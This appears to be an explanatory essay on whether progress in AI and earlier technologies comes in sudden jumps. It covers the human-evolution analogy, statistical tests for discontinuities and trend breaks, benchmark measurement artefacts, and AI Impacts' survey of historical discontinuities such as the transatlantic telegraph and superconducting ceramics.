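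Pope thinks AI has no comparable waste to eliminate. Developers put most of their computing power into training one large model rather than millions of small ones that they then delete. They train each new model from scratch, but each uses several times as much computing power as the last. If the factor is ten, all the earlier models together used only about 11% as much as the newest, so reusing that work would gain little. Pope still thinks AI progress could become very fast if AI systems took over AI research or gathered their own training data, though he expects a smaller jump than culture gave humans.

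Critics point out that many animals learn by watching their parents, so some knowledge passed between generations long before humans existed. If passing on more of it was so useful, it is odd that other species didn't do so. Something else must have changed, perhaps the arrival of language or of the first ideas worth passing on. Pope explains why the change was so large, but not why it began when it did. That weakens his conclusion about AI, because he needs to know what the mechanism was before he can rule it out.

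AI may also have a bottleneck in retaining what it learns. A language model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, so what it works out in a conversation reaches later models only if somebody saves it and trains them on it. A better way to keep such knowledge might cause a trend break. But developers already have strong reasons to look for better methods, and partial solutions would be useful.

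### One mind or many

Culture can also cross a threshold without any jump in individual ability. Yudkowsky's essay on cascades uses the first nuclear reactor as a physical example. Each atom that split released neutrons, which could split more atoms. If each split causes 0.9994 further splits on average, the reaction dies out. The Chicago reactor reached 1.0006, and its intensity doubled every two minutes. Similarly, a skill disappears if each person who has it teaches it to slightly fewer than one other person on average, and spreads if the number is slightly above one. Two species could therefore be almost equally intelligent, with skills spreading in one and dying out in the other.

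The dates suggest that much of the human lead is collective in this way. *Homo sapiens* has existed for roughly 300,000 years but has farmed for only about the last 12,000. For the first 96% of that time, people had brains broadly like ours but no farms, cities or writing, so the steepest rise in achievement came with little change in the individual brain.

Individual ability was necessary too. Yudkowsky imagines chimpanzees that could transfer skills directly from brain to brain, and he doubts that they would understand linear algebra even after a million years. When two factors are both necessary, there is no clear way to divide the credit between them.

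He also considers whether sharing knowledge was a gain that can happen only once. Going from keeping nothing to keeping 1% of what people learn might matter far more than going from 1% to 99%, in which case AI has little left to gain from it. But he notes that the printing press seems to have brought larger gains than writing did, even though people could already pass on knowledge. AI systems can copy themselves and might exchange whole skills, so he suspects that humans have barely crossed the threshold for sharing knowledge.

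If the human jump was mainly individual, the comparable event in AI would be a sudden rise in what one system can do, and ordinary benchmarks should detect it. If the human jump was mainly collective, tests of one system at a time could miss the comparable event in AI.

### How much a single case can show

Part of the gap between humans and chimpanzees exists because the species in between died out. *Homo erectus* made stone tools, and Neanderthals, whose brains may have been larger than ours, survived until about 40,000 years ago. If those species were still alive, their achievements and ours would form a much more gradual series, like the one from simpler to more complex eyes. Humans also differ from chimpanzees in their language, hands, use of fire and length of childhood. Biologists can compare eyes that evolved separately to see which features always occur together, but they can't do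 the same for human abilities because there is only one case.

Selection bias also affects the human case. Only a species that has made the transition can wonder how hard it was, and it would see a success even if nearly every other planet had failed. Yudkowsky explains the effect with lockpickers who have five hours to open five locks, each of which takes far longer than that on average. The few who succeed will have spent about the same time on every lock, even if one lock is normally ten times as hard as another. Very unlikely steps in evolution should therefore be spread widely across the history of life. With five such steps in four billion years, the chance that a particular one took five million years or less is under 1%. This bias may hide how hard it was for apes to evolve, but it probably doesn't hide much about the difficulty of getting from apes to humans.

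People also chose the human example because it is extreme. Thousands of other animal lineages evolved over the same five million years, and none produced anything like it. Yudkowsky sees the lack of rivals as evidence for his view. He argues that if intelligence became ever harder to improve, other species should be close behind us, just as millions of species are poisonous and none has a monopoly on poison. But Neanderthals were close behind us, and the first species to get far ahead may have prevented others from following.

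Christiano suggests that the more likely shifting selection was to produce a history like ours, the weaker that history is as evidence about intelligence itself. Suppose someone starts with a 10% belief that intelligence naturally improves in jumps, and that a rise like ours would be certain if it does. If shifting selection had a 30% chance of producing the same rise without any such tendency, seeing the rise should increase that belief to about 27%. If that chance was only 1%, the belief should increase to about 92%. Since selection did shift, and culture offers another route to the same result, a figure nearer 30% seems more reasonable. The human case should then make a jump in AI noticeably more plausible, but not the most likely outcome for someone who began by thinking it improbable.

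## How to test for jumps in a record of progress

Human evolution is a single case that nobody measured as it happened. Technologies have dated measurements, so they allow a proper test for jumps. But anyone who looks through enough graphs will find sudden rises in some of them, so a tester should choose a procedure before looking.

### Preparing the record

The measure should be one that people were already trying to improve. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* suggests the amount of cotton one worker can clean in a day, and rules out the number of live fish in Times Square. The number of fish would jump if somebody installed an aquarium there, but nobody would learn anything about technology from it. Some people say AlphaZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind, was a jump in the ability to play several games with one system. AI Impacts asks whether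 anyone had tried to improve that ability before, because a large early gain is unsurprising if nobody had.

The tester then chooses between a linear scale, on which equal steps represent equal amounts, and a logarithmic scale, on which they represent equal percentage changes. The better choice is the one on which the earlier progress forms the straightest line, judged without looking at the suspected jump.

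The next step is to build the frontier series, which gives the best value that any system had reached by each date. Dates are often vague. If AI Impacts knows only that an advance came between 2010 and 2015, it enters the advance under 2015. This avoids recording an advance before it happened, but it can record several years of gradual gains as one step.

Finally, the tester needs an earlier trend to compare with, which requires at least two points and preferably more. AI Impacts calculates the trend by dividing the gain between the first and last points of a chosen stretch by the number of years between them. The choice of starting point is a matter of judgement, so the tester should publish it with the result.

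### Four tests on an invented series

Suppose these are the highest scores any system had reached on some test by the end of each year, and that researchers published a new training method at the start of year 6.

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best score | 20 | 22 | 23 | 26 | 28 | 40 | 43 | 45 | 49 | 52 |
| Gain | | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 12 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |

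To look for a discontinuity, the tester works out how many years early the score of 40 arrived:

years early = (observed level − predicted level) / earlier yearly rate

The score rose from 20 to 28 in four years, or 2 points a year, so the prediction for year 6 is 30. The actual score of 40 is (40 − 30) / 2 = 5 years early. AI Impacts counts only discontinuities of more than 10 years, and calls those of more than 100 years large. These thresholds suit technologies with centuries of history, but in a field with five years of data, an advance that comes five years early is a major event.

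AI Impacts also has a researcher judge whether each discontinuity is "robust", meaning that the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to be a real departure from it. The trend in this example was clear enough, since the first five scores lie within about a point of a straight line and the sixth is 10 points above that line.

Gain concentration shows how much of the progress came from the largest steps. The simplest version is

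share of the largest step = largest gain / total gain

which is 12/32, or 38%. Nine equal steps would give 11% each. M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, use a different version for the specifications of electronic components, such as memory speed. They take three-year windows that open with a large advance and calculate

first-year share = first year's gain / gain over all three years

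For years 6 to 8 this gives 12/(12 + 3 + 2), or 71%, compared with 33% for an even rise. (M'Hamdi and Jeong use logarithms of the values, so their gains are percentage gains.)

A trend-break test asks whether two slopes describe the series better than one. Two slopes will always fit at least as well, because they are more flexible, so the test needs a penalty for the extra flexibility. A common choice is the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC:

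BIC = n × ln(RSS / n) + k × ln(n)

Here n is the number of points and k is the number of values the tester had to estimate, such as slopes and the date of the break. RSS is the sum of the squared distances between the points and the fitted line. The tester chooses the description with the lowest BIC.

| Description | k | RSS | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One straight line | 2 | 61.3 | 22.7 |
| A jump in year 6, same slope before and after | 4 | 6.6 | 5.1 |
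| A jump in year 6, slope rises from 2 to 3 | 5 | 1.6 | −6.8 |

The last of the three descriptions is the best, so the series has a trend break as well as a discontinuity. Testers can easily forget the middle row, but without it they could mistake a jump in level for a change in rate.

Another way to guard against too much flexibility is to fit each curve to the early part of a record and see how well it predicts the rest. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) does this with eight kinds of curve, and ranks them mainly by their errors over the following six months. (Epoch AI is a research group that tracks AI progress.)

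The step-size test asks whether a few steps dominate by more than chance would explain. This requires a model of chance. A simple one is that the gains are independent and follow an exponential distribution, in which small gains are common and large ones are rare. The largest of nine such gains supplies (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/9)/9 of the total on average, which is 31%. The chance that it supplies at least a share s is roughly

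chance = m × (1 − s)^(m − 1)

where m is the number of steps. For the invented series this is 9 × 0.625 to the eighth power, or 21%. About one random series in five would therefore have a largest step at least as dominant as the one in year 6.

A gain of 12 points is extraordinary if gains normally vary as little as the other eight, which are all between 1 and 4 points. But nine steps are too few to establish how much variation is normal. A longer history of the same technology, or records of similar ones, would be a better guide.

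These tests cannot yet show whether the faster progress after year 6 is only a burst. If it is, yearly gains should eventually fall back to about 2 points, but they had not done so by year 10.

### How a record can create or hide a jump

A series that tracks the best result so far always moves in steps, because it changes only when an attempt sets a record. If every attempt is an independent draw from the same distribution of quality, the tenth attempt has a 1 in 10 chance of being the best so far, and the hundredth has a 1 in 100 chance. On average, 10 attempts produce about 3 records, 100 produce about 5, and 1,000 produce between 7 and 8. Plotted against the number of attempts, the best result so far shows longer and longer plateaus separated by sudden rises, even though the process hasn't changed.

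*Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (Yin and Wang, 2026) studied 6.8 million attempts at about 6,700 tasks, including programming contests, Formula 1 racing and 385 AI tasks. Records were more common than random draws would produce, but less common than if every attempt had the same chance of setting one. They also came in clusters. The longer a task had gone without a record, the longer the wait for the next one tended to be.

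Yin and Wang explain the clustering of records by supposing that people sometimes start afresh and otherwise improve the best existing design one part at a time. After each success they move on to another part, where improvements are still easy to find. Some of the clustering may simply reflect differences in difficulty, since the waits between records are short throughout an easy task and long throughout a hard one. Either way, a run of records after a discovery is weak evidence of a burst unless the records come faster than in the runs that normally occur in the field.

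Selecting windows by their first year can also make progress look more concentrated than it is. Suppose a die roll determines how many points a technology gains each year. Across all three-year windows, the first year supplies a third of the gain on average. If the tester keeps only the windows that start with a six, that average rises to 48%, even though the gains still come from the same die.

The effect is even stronger when most years bring no progress. If the technology advances by one fixed step only when the die shows a six, the windows that start with an advance have an average first-year share of 84%. M'Hamdi and Jeong report 79.3% for 73 windows that start with a rise of at least about 26%, which is no higher than independent, equal steps could produce. They acknowledge that their figure depends on starting with an advance, and that it still needs to be compared with models of smooth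 progress and of rare events.

The choice of scale can reverse a result. In the invented series, progress speeds up after the jump on a linear scale, from 2 points a year to 3, but slows down on a logarithmic scale, from about 8.8% a year at the start to about 6.8%. The logarithmic scale also shrinks the jump from 5 years early to 3.2. History has more extreme examples. According to AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), the steamship *Great Eastern* came about 400 years early if ship size was growing exponentially, but only 11 or 13 years early if its percentage growth was itself increasing.

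Test scores have a scale problem of their own. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the typical relation between a model's ability, C, and its score on a benchmark of difficulty D:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

The number a controls how steeply the score rises. If ability increases steadily, so that a × (C − D) goes from −4 to 4 in steps of 2, the scores are 2%, 12%, 50%, 88% and 98%. Someone who watched only this benchmark would see a jump in the middle and then a slowdown. A real jump in ability near the top would hardly show, because the scores there are already close to 100%.

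Ho and colleagues reduce this problem by fitting the formula to 38 benchmarks and 179 models at once, which places every model on a common scale. The method assumes that one number can describe a model's ability. Also, two indices built from many of the same benchmarks can share errors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

Pass-or-fail scoring can also make steady improvement look like a jump. A system that gets each step of a ten-step task right 80% of the time completes the whole task in 11% of attempts. At 95% per step, it succeeds in 60%.

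The timing of releases can also distort the record. If a developer's ability grows by 12 points a year and it releases one model a year, the public frontier rises in jumps of 12 points and is on average 6 points behind the developer's ability. If the developer switches to monthly releases, the average gap shrinks to half a point, so the public frontier catches up by 5.5 points even though the developer's own progress hasn't sped up. Epoch AI therefore builds its frontier series in four ways, one of which draws a straight line between successive records so that a period with many releases doesn't automatically look like one of faster progress.

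A sudden rise in spending can produce a real jump in performance without a new mechanism. If a company trains a model of a familiar design with ten times the usual compute, the jump in its score reflects the larger budget. A good idea can also barely move the score if budgets fall just as it arrives.

Searching for a break can also produce false alarms. Ho and colleagues tested their own search on simulated data. The search tries different dates and reports an acceleration if the slope after the best date is much steeper than the slope before it. When the speed of progress doubled, the search usually detected the change within two or three months, provided the data were not too noisy. But it also reported an acceleration in 38% of the simulations in which nothing had changed. If one period in ten contained a real acceleration and the search never missed one, 100 periods would produce 10 correct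 alarms and about 34 false ones, so only 23% of the alarms would be correct. Ho and colleagues recommend the search only for flagging cases that deserve a closer look.

Whether a record shows a jump can depend on the measure, even when the systems and tasks are the same. In *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), 20 language models planned AI experiments, which another AI system then carried out. One measure was how much less experimental compute a model needed than a human expert to reach the same result. Among the leading models, this advantage doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3 months after that. The other measure, the quality of the final result regardless of compute, doubled every 14.6 months with no acceleration.

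Diminishing returns may explain part of the difference. If each extra point takes more compute than the last, a model slightly ahead in points can be far ahead in compute. Both measures are reasonable, so a tester has to say in advance which one a claim is about.

### Designing a test for AI

A good test would start with a public list of new mechanisms, each with a date, written before anyone knows how much they will matter. Without such a list, a tester can find a break first and then look for a mechanism to credit, and there will nearly always be one from a nearby month. For example, people often credit a speed-up in AI progress in 2024 to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. But *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* points out that in one series the faster trend seems to begin around February or March 2024. OpenAI did not release o1-preview,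 the first model with this method built in, until September, and several models without it are also on the faster trend. The method might still explain most of the speed-up, since a fitted date can easily be wrong by some months.

The list has to include mechanisms that experts expected to matter but that did not. Suppose it has 20 entries, and progress speeds up after 3 of them. The tester can run the same tests on random dates to find out how often progress speeds up by chance. If it does so after 10% of those dates, chance alone would produce an average of 2 successes in 20, and 3 or more about a third of the time. Someone who studied only the 3 successes would conclude that new mechanisms reliably speed up progress.

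Compute is the hardest factor to control for. The cleanest method is to train models with and without the mechanism using the same amount of compute, and to repeat this at several model sizes. Small experiments are affordable, but they could miss a mechanism that helps only at very large scale.

For the largest systems, the tester has to adjust for compute instead. Ho and colleagues write ability as

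C = k × ln(F) + b

where F is the amount of calculation used in training, k is the benefit of more compute and b is everything else, including better methods. They estimate k from families of models that share the same recipe and differ in size. The tester can then look for jumps in b.

This adjustment is rough, because three generations of Meta's LLaMA models give values of k from 0.12 to 0.20. Suppose a new system is 0.55 units better on the scale, about a year's gain at the frontier, and used ten times as much compute. The extra compute accounts for 0.28 units with the lowest k and 0.46 with the highest. That leaves between 0.09 and 0.27 units for everything else, a threefold difference. A tester should report the result for the whole range of k.

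A test for jumps should use several measures and give partial credit wherever a task has stages. The measures should also cover more than mathematics and programming. Computers can check answers in those fields automatically, which makes it easy to train AI for them, and Epoch AI warns that a speed-up there may not extend to other work.

The tester should also note whether the developer published the mechanism. In programming contests, Yin and Wang found about 2.3 times as many records in phases when everyone could see the best solution as in phases when nobody could. A secret mechanism might give its owner a steady run of records without any burst of records in the rest of the field.

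Finally, the tester writes down what each claim predicts. The thresholds in this example are arbitrary, but fixing them in advance prevents anyone from adjusting them to suit the result.

| Claim | Prediction for the compute-adjusted score |
|---|---|
| Discontinuity | The first system with the mechanism is at least two years early |
| Burst | The yearly rate at least doubles for two years, then returns to within a quarter of the old rate for the next two |
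| Trend break | The yearly rate at least doubles and stays there for all four years |
| Lumps | The three largest steps in ten years supply a larger share of progress than in 95% of random series |

It makes sense to register the same predictions for the unadjusted score, because that is closer to what users will notice.

### How many models the test needs

A single model can reveal a discontinuity if the earlier trend is clear and the jump is large compared with the usual scatter. A trend break takes more. The standard formula for the uncertainty of a fitted slope leads to this rule of thumb:

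models needed before and after = 190 × (scatter / (change in yearly rate × years))²

Scatter is the typical distance of a model from the trend, and "years" is the length of the period on each side of the break. The rule gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Suppose the scatter equals half a year of progress at the old rate, and the rate doubles. With one year of data on each side, the tester needs about 47 models before the break and 47 after. With two years on each side, about 12 and 12 are enough, so waiting helps more than collecting more models from the same months. Very large changes need fewer models. If the rate rises to nearly five times its old value, as in Jaffe and Sherburn's compute measure, about four models on each side could be enough with one year of data on each side.

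The rule assumes that the tester knows the date of the possible break and that the models' errors are independent. In practice, the date may be uncertain, and the errors may be related because models from one company often share methods and data. Li (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, simulated a BIC-based search for sudden shifts in short ecological records. To find a single shift at least 80% of the time, the search needed about 30 points and a shift twice as large as the scatter. In a harder case, with 18 points and two very large shifts, its success rate fell from 75% to 35% when errors tended to persist from one point to the next. Li studied shifts between flat levels, not changes in slope, and used an automated research system for much of the work, so the figures are only a rough guide, but they suggest caution about breaks in series of 10 or 20 models. Ten points were enough in the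 invented series because its jump was about 20 times the scatter.

With only a few models in the record, very different forecasts can also fit the data. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures progress by how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks a system can complete, and fits an exponential curve to the results. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) instead fits S-shaped curves, one for the basic models and one for the addition of reasoning. The forecasts are similar until about July 2026, after which METR's keeps accelerating and the paper's levels off. Within the paper's own model, the S-shaped curves did better than the alternatives, but only on the data used to fit them, which is weak evidence about future progress. The paper's forecast also assumes no further breakthrough as large as reasoning.

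Telling a burst from a trend break requires models from three periods: before the mechanism was found, during the faster progress, and after a burst should have ended. At two years and 12 models per period, the test takes 36 models over six years, and no statistical method can shorten that wait by much.

Testing for lumps takes the most data, because the sample size is the number of steps, not the number of models. With 9 steps, the largest would have to supply about 48% of all progress to be clearly larger than chance would produce under the exponential model. With 40 steps, about 16% would be enough. Combining five measures of the same nine releases adds little evidence, because the number of releases stays the same.

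## Jumps in technologies before AI

Between 2015 and 2020, AI Impacts searched the history of technology for discontinuities. Its researchers collected candidates from their own knowledge, web searches and members of the public, to whom they offered a bounty. For each candidate, they chose one or more measures, such as the weight of the largest ship, and looked for dated records.

The latest version of their results, from April 2020, covers 38 trends in 21 areas of technology. Twenty of the trends contained at least one discontinuity of more than 10 years, and 15 contained at least one of more than 100 years. The researchers counted 88 discontinuities, 39 of them over 100 years, and traced them to 63 events. Most of these events stand out only against sparse or irregular trends, where a sudden departure means little. Ten events produced a jump of more than 100 years that was clearly outside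 the earlier trend.

| Event | Year | What jumped | Years early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| Steamship *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Ship size | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
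| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of travel across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive power per kilogram | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile | 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| The ceramic YBa2Cu3O7 | 1987 | Highest temperature of a superconductor | 140 |

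Earlier versions of the page give other counts. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020), a post by the project's first-named author, gives 37 trends in its opening and 38 in its summary. Grace expects better data to change many details, but would be surprised if the list of ten gained or lost more than three entries.

### A new material and an enormous ship

A superconductor carries electricity without any resistance once it is cold enough. Physicists discovered the effect in mercury in 1911, at 4.2 degrees above absolute zero. As they found materials that worked at higher temperatures, the record rose by about 0.41 degrees a year. A theory from 1957 seemed to rule out superconductors above roughly 30 degrees. In 1986 two researchers found that a ceramic containing copper and oxygen, a surprising material for a superconductor, worked at about that temperature. The next year a related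 ceramic, YBa2Cu3O7, worked at over 90 degrees, a temperature that would have taken another 140 years to reach at the old rate.

The basic mechanism here was the new family of ceramics, and its first member brought only a modest advance. AI Impacts estimates that this advance came 26 years early, but does not count it as a clear departure from the trend. The first follow-up brought the big step. By 1988 other ceramics had raised the record to about 125 degrees, and AI Impacts estimates the new pace at 5.7 degrees a year, 14 times the old one. This looks like a trend break as well as a discontinuity, but AI Impacts looked for jumps only up to 1993, and six years of fast progress could also be a temporary burst.

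The *Great Eastern* did not depend on a comparable discovery. The British engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel built a ship about five times as heavy as any before it, and the best explanation Grace found was that he thought it was a good idea. He designed it to carry passengers to the Far East, but too few people wanted to go. Its owners never filled the holds, lost money for years and sold the ship, which then laid the second telegraph cable listed in the table. Nobody built a larger ship for about forty years. The earlier trend implied that this would take 400 years, so the trend was probably a poor guide to begin with.

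The Paris Gun, which Germany used to shell Paris in the First World War, also shows how designers can produce a jump by giving up other qualities. It fired shells 42 kilometres into the air, but the shells carried little explosive, the gun was too inaccurate to hit a target smaller than a city, and the barrel wore out quickly. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been possible for some time without being worth building.

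Single features like altitude and ship size jumped far more often than broader measures. The 16 trends in product features had an average of 4.6 discontinuities each. The six trends that came closer to measuring a product's overall performance averaged 0.3 each, and none of those discontinuities exceeded 100 years of progress at the previous rate. The three trends that took costs into account had none, though Grace notes that these were especially hard to measure, so the researchers may have missed some. This is a reason to expect more jumps in AI systems' scores on narrow tests than in their value to users.

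### When an old method reaches a threshold

Ships held the speed record for crossing the Atlantic until 1919, when a converted bomber crossed in about 16 hours, at four times the speed of the fastest liner. Aeroplanes had been improving for 16 years, but until then none could fly the roughly 1,600 miles without landing. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, roughly what the fastest liner averaged in 1909. Grace estimates that with enough range it would have been about six years ahead of the ships. Because aeroplanes lacked that range until 1919, 16 years of gains in speed entered the record at once.

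The intercontinental missile was bound to cause an even larger jump. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, like a thrown ball, so its range depends on its speed. To coast across the Atlantic, it has to travel at about 7,000 knots, while the fastest aeroplane on record for the crossing had managed 288. Grace points out that someone who followed the speed of rockets could have predicted this jump, although the record of Atlantic crossings gave no sign of it.

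This is an example, with real numbers, of the payoff threshold described in the discussion of missing parts. It is also a partial answer to Yudkowsky's complaint that a historian can find a continuous-looking step in any development. Even if only a few specialists followed the right measure at the time, other people could have used it to prepare.

The size of the telegraph jump depended heavily on what people wanted to send. Before 1858, a message took more than a week to cross the Atlantic by ship. The first cable carried 98 words in 16 hours. At that rate, a message of more than about 1,400 words would still have arrived sooner by ship. AI Impacts measured the time to send 140 characters and found a jump equal to about 2,000 years of progress at the previous rate. It found no discontinuity in a broader measure of communications, the amount of information a line can carry multiplied by the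 distance.

### How common the large jumps are

Of the 38 trends, 12 (32%) had at least one clear jump of more than 100 years. The share in technology generally is probably lower, because people nominated these trends for looking abrupt. Suppose 1,000 trends exist and 30 of them contain such a jump. If nominators find 12 of the 30 and add 26 smooth trends by mistake, 32% of their sample will have jumps, although the true share is 3%. AI Impacts therefore calls its figures a loose upper bound. The true share could still exceed that bound, since the researchers examined some trends for only short periods and may have missed jumps outside them. After the project, Grace thought jumps were more common than she had previously believed, partly because the researchers found many where they were not looking for them.

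One forecaster tried to get a fairer sample by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, whose editors presumably did not choose entries with discontinuities in mind. After reading a little about each, he judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably did not. He called 12 of the discontinuities big, or 24% of the list. He then assumed that only a third of those 12 would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which leaves 4 in 50, or roughly 10% after rounding up.

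The adjustment is a guess, but it has some support. Eight of the 50 technologies also appear in AI Impacts' study, and three of those eight had a large and clear jump there. A bigger problem is that the entries differ in breadth. A field like robotics contains hundreds of possible measures, so a jump in one of them is little evidence about the rest. Wikipedia's editors may also remember dramatic inventions better than dull ones, which would make jumps too common even in this sample.

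The same forecaster estimated that, leaving out printing, big jumps came after 88 years on average, counting from 1750 or from the technology's start if that was later. This suggests a chance of about 1% a year for a technology that will have such a jump, and about 0.1% a year for one picked at random. AI Impacts also arrived at about 0.1% a year, but it used trends that people had picked for their jumps, so the agreement is partly luck. For AI, the forecaster raised the chance of a large jump to 30%, and the yearly chance to about 2% if there will be one. He admitted that he had no principled method for this, so the higher figures add little to the evidence from history.

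### Smaller steps in ordinary products

Most technologies never have a jump like the telegraph's, but their progress is still uneven. M'Hamdi and Jeong examined about 1.74 million records of electronic components from two distributors' catalogues. Their detailed analysis covers 29 hand-picked specifications, such as the clock speed of memory chips. For each specification, they tracked the level that only the best 1% of a year's products reached, and counted an advance whenever the record for that level rose by more than about 26% between consecutive years with usable data. They treated advances in consecutive years as a single episode. Of the 63 episodes, 49 (77.8%) lasted only one observed year.

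This result does not depend much on the 26% threshold. With thresholds from 12% to a doubling, the share of one-year episodes stays between 72% and 83%. With a threshold of about 2.5 times, only 18 episodes remain, and all last one year. The lower thresholds are the more useful check, because a specification that improved by 20% every year would grow sixfold in ten years without ever counting as an advance at the 26% threshold. If much of the progress had been like that, lowering the threshold to 12% should have revealed many long episodes.

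But chance would also produce short episodes. In M'Hamdi and Jeong's wider set of 204 specifications, 270 of 2,449 yearly observations (11%) contain an advance. If each year had an independent 11% chance of an advance, about 89% of episodes would end after one year. The actual share was 77.8%, so if the 29 specifications advanced about as often as the wider set, advances came in neighbouring years slightly more often than they would by chance. Some episodes that appear to last one year may also have been longer, because a gap in the catalogues can make several years of gains look like one year's.

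M'Hamdi and Jeong's other main result, the average first-year share of 79.3%, could come entirely from their choice of windows, as the previous section explained. So neither figure is good evidence that progress in components is more concentrated than random, unrelated improvements would be, though both show that it is far from smooth.

Marketing researchers had already found a similar pattern in consumer technologies. In 2005 Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis studied 14 technologies in four markets and found that performance rose in steps with little improvement in between, according to M'Hamdi and Jeong's summary. *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) turned this finding into a forecasting model called Step And Wait, which predicts how long a technology will stay at its current level and how far it will then rise. On 25 technologies with a combined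 804 years of data, the model forecast better than smooth curves such as Moore's law, the rule that the performance of computer chips doubles at regular intervals.

Technologies that had already taken many steps tended to take smaller ones with shorter waits between them, while those with long waits continued to take large steps. When more technologies competed in a market, the steps became smaller and the waits longer. Sood and colleagues attribute the smaller steps to rival technologies dividing a limited supply of money and researchers. They had also considered that rivalry might spur breakthroughs.

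Predicting the date of a particular step is much harder. M'Hamdi and Jeong tried to forecast advances from the history of each specification and then added 20 facts about the products and manufacturers. The additions made the forecasts worse in 15 of 19 years. When the fuller model put the chance of an advance at 20% to 30%, an advance followed only 11% of the time.

Yin and Wang found the same unevenness in the number of attempts people need to set a new record. In their nine fields, from superconductors to Formula 1, most attempts fall within a few very long waits between records. In their model, the number of records after n attempts grows roughly as n / ln(n). Going from a thousand attempts to a million multiplies the records by about 500, whereas independent random attempts would only double them. Yin and Wang count a record that barely beats the last one the same as one that doubles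 it, so their results show the timing of improvements but not their size.

A competitor can leave its rivals behind even through small improvements. In data-science contests that kept the best solution secret, the current record holder continued to set records at a nearly constant rate, while everyone else's chance of setting one fell steadily.

### Why modest steps are common and century-sized ones rare

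These findings are compatible because they measure a step in different ways, either by how much the technology improves or by how many years early the improvement comes at the usual rate of progress. Suppose a component normally improves by 10% a year and then gains 26% in one year. That gain counts as an advance in M'Hamdi and Jeong's study, but it comes less than a year and a half early. To be 100 years early, the component would have to improve about 15,000-fold in a year. A technology that normally improves by 1% a year would need only a 2.7-fold improvement in a year to be 100 years early.

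Slow trends are therefore much more likely to produce jumps worth a century of earlier progress, and many of the ten events broke records that had been rising very slowly. The tallest structures took 7,000 years to go from 5 to 13 metres before the Pyramid of Djoser reached 62.5. Chemical explosives had improved about fourfold in a thousand years. AI measures typically rise so fast that a 100-year jump is close to impossible, so not finding one would be weak evidence that AI progress is smooth. It would be more sensible to look for jumps of three or four years.

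Large jumps also account for less of total progress than their fame suggests. Across AI Impacts' 38 trends, clear jumps equal to more than 100 years of progress at the previous rate made up 14% of all progress on average, and 38% in the trends that had at least one. Most progress came in other ways, even though people chose these trends for their jumps.

### Whether jumps follow new basic mechanisms

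Only two of the ten events came directly from new physics or a new class of material: nuclear weapons and the superconducting ceramic. Four others applied a known method to a harder task, since people already had land telegraphs, aeroplanes and rockets. The remaining four were a pyramid, a ship, a gun and a bridge of extraordinary size or reach. This division is debatable, because the George Washington Bridge relied on a new theory of how stiff a long bridge needs to be, which let its designer make the deck far thinner for its length than usual.

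To know whether a new mechanism makes a jump likely, researchers would also have to count the mechanisms that caused none, and the survey contains several. Penicillin caused no discontinuity in American deaths from syphilis, partly because an earlier, much more unpleasant drug already worked. After the printing press was invented, the doubling time of book production fell from 104 years to 43, but the jump in output was not much larger than others in nearby centuries. From a quick look, Grace estimates that about 70 basic discoveries on the level of nuclear fission or the new superconductors were made in the 20th century. Two jumps out of 70 would be a rate of 3%, which is probably too low for this purpose, because few of those discoveries immediately gave anyone a new ability and nobody has checked most of them for jumps.

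The survey gives more support to a link between jumps and sharp changes in the rate of progress. Grace counted 15 trends with such a change, and in 14 of them such a change coincided with a jump. For example, after the Fairey Delta 2, a British jet, set the airspeed record in 1956, the record began to rise by 129 miles an hour each year instead of 16. Grace made the count quickly and says someone should check it before relying on it.

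Sparse records could produce part of this link. Suppose a measure that has risen by 1 point a year speeds up to 20 points a year, and the next reading comes six years later. That reading will show a gain of 120 points where the old trend predicted 6, so it will count as a discontinuity of 114 years, although no single year was exceptional. This can't explain the superconductors, whose record jumped within about a year, but it could matter for older technologies that have readings only every few decades.

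Yin and Wang's records do not settle the question either. Their model of fresh starts and piecemeal improvements produces almost the same pattern of long waits and clusters of records with any share of fresh starts, even zero. A run of records is therefore not evidence that somebody has just found a new mechanism.

The historical data do not show how often a new basic mechanism causes a jump, or whether jumps are more common after one than at other times. Grace lists as open questions whether discontinuities come more from insights than from steady work on known methods, and how often "a new kind of thing" is responsible. Answering these questions would require a dated list of mechanisms chosen without regard to what followed, and none of these studies started from one.

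## How much single inventions contributed to AI

AI researchers can measure the contribution of a single invention more directly than historians can. They take it out of a modern system, train the system again and measure how much worse it does.

Researchers usually measure an invention's contribution by algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little compute a method needs to reach a given result. If an old method needs 1,000 hours to reach a certain score and a new one needs 100 hours on the same machine, the new method brings a tenfold gain. Successive gains multiply, so two tenfold gains make a hundredfold gain, and each deserves half the credit. Researchers therefore divide the credit in proportion to the logarithm of each gain, so that a tenfold gain counts as one unit and a hundredfold gain as two.

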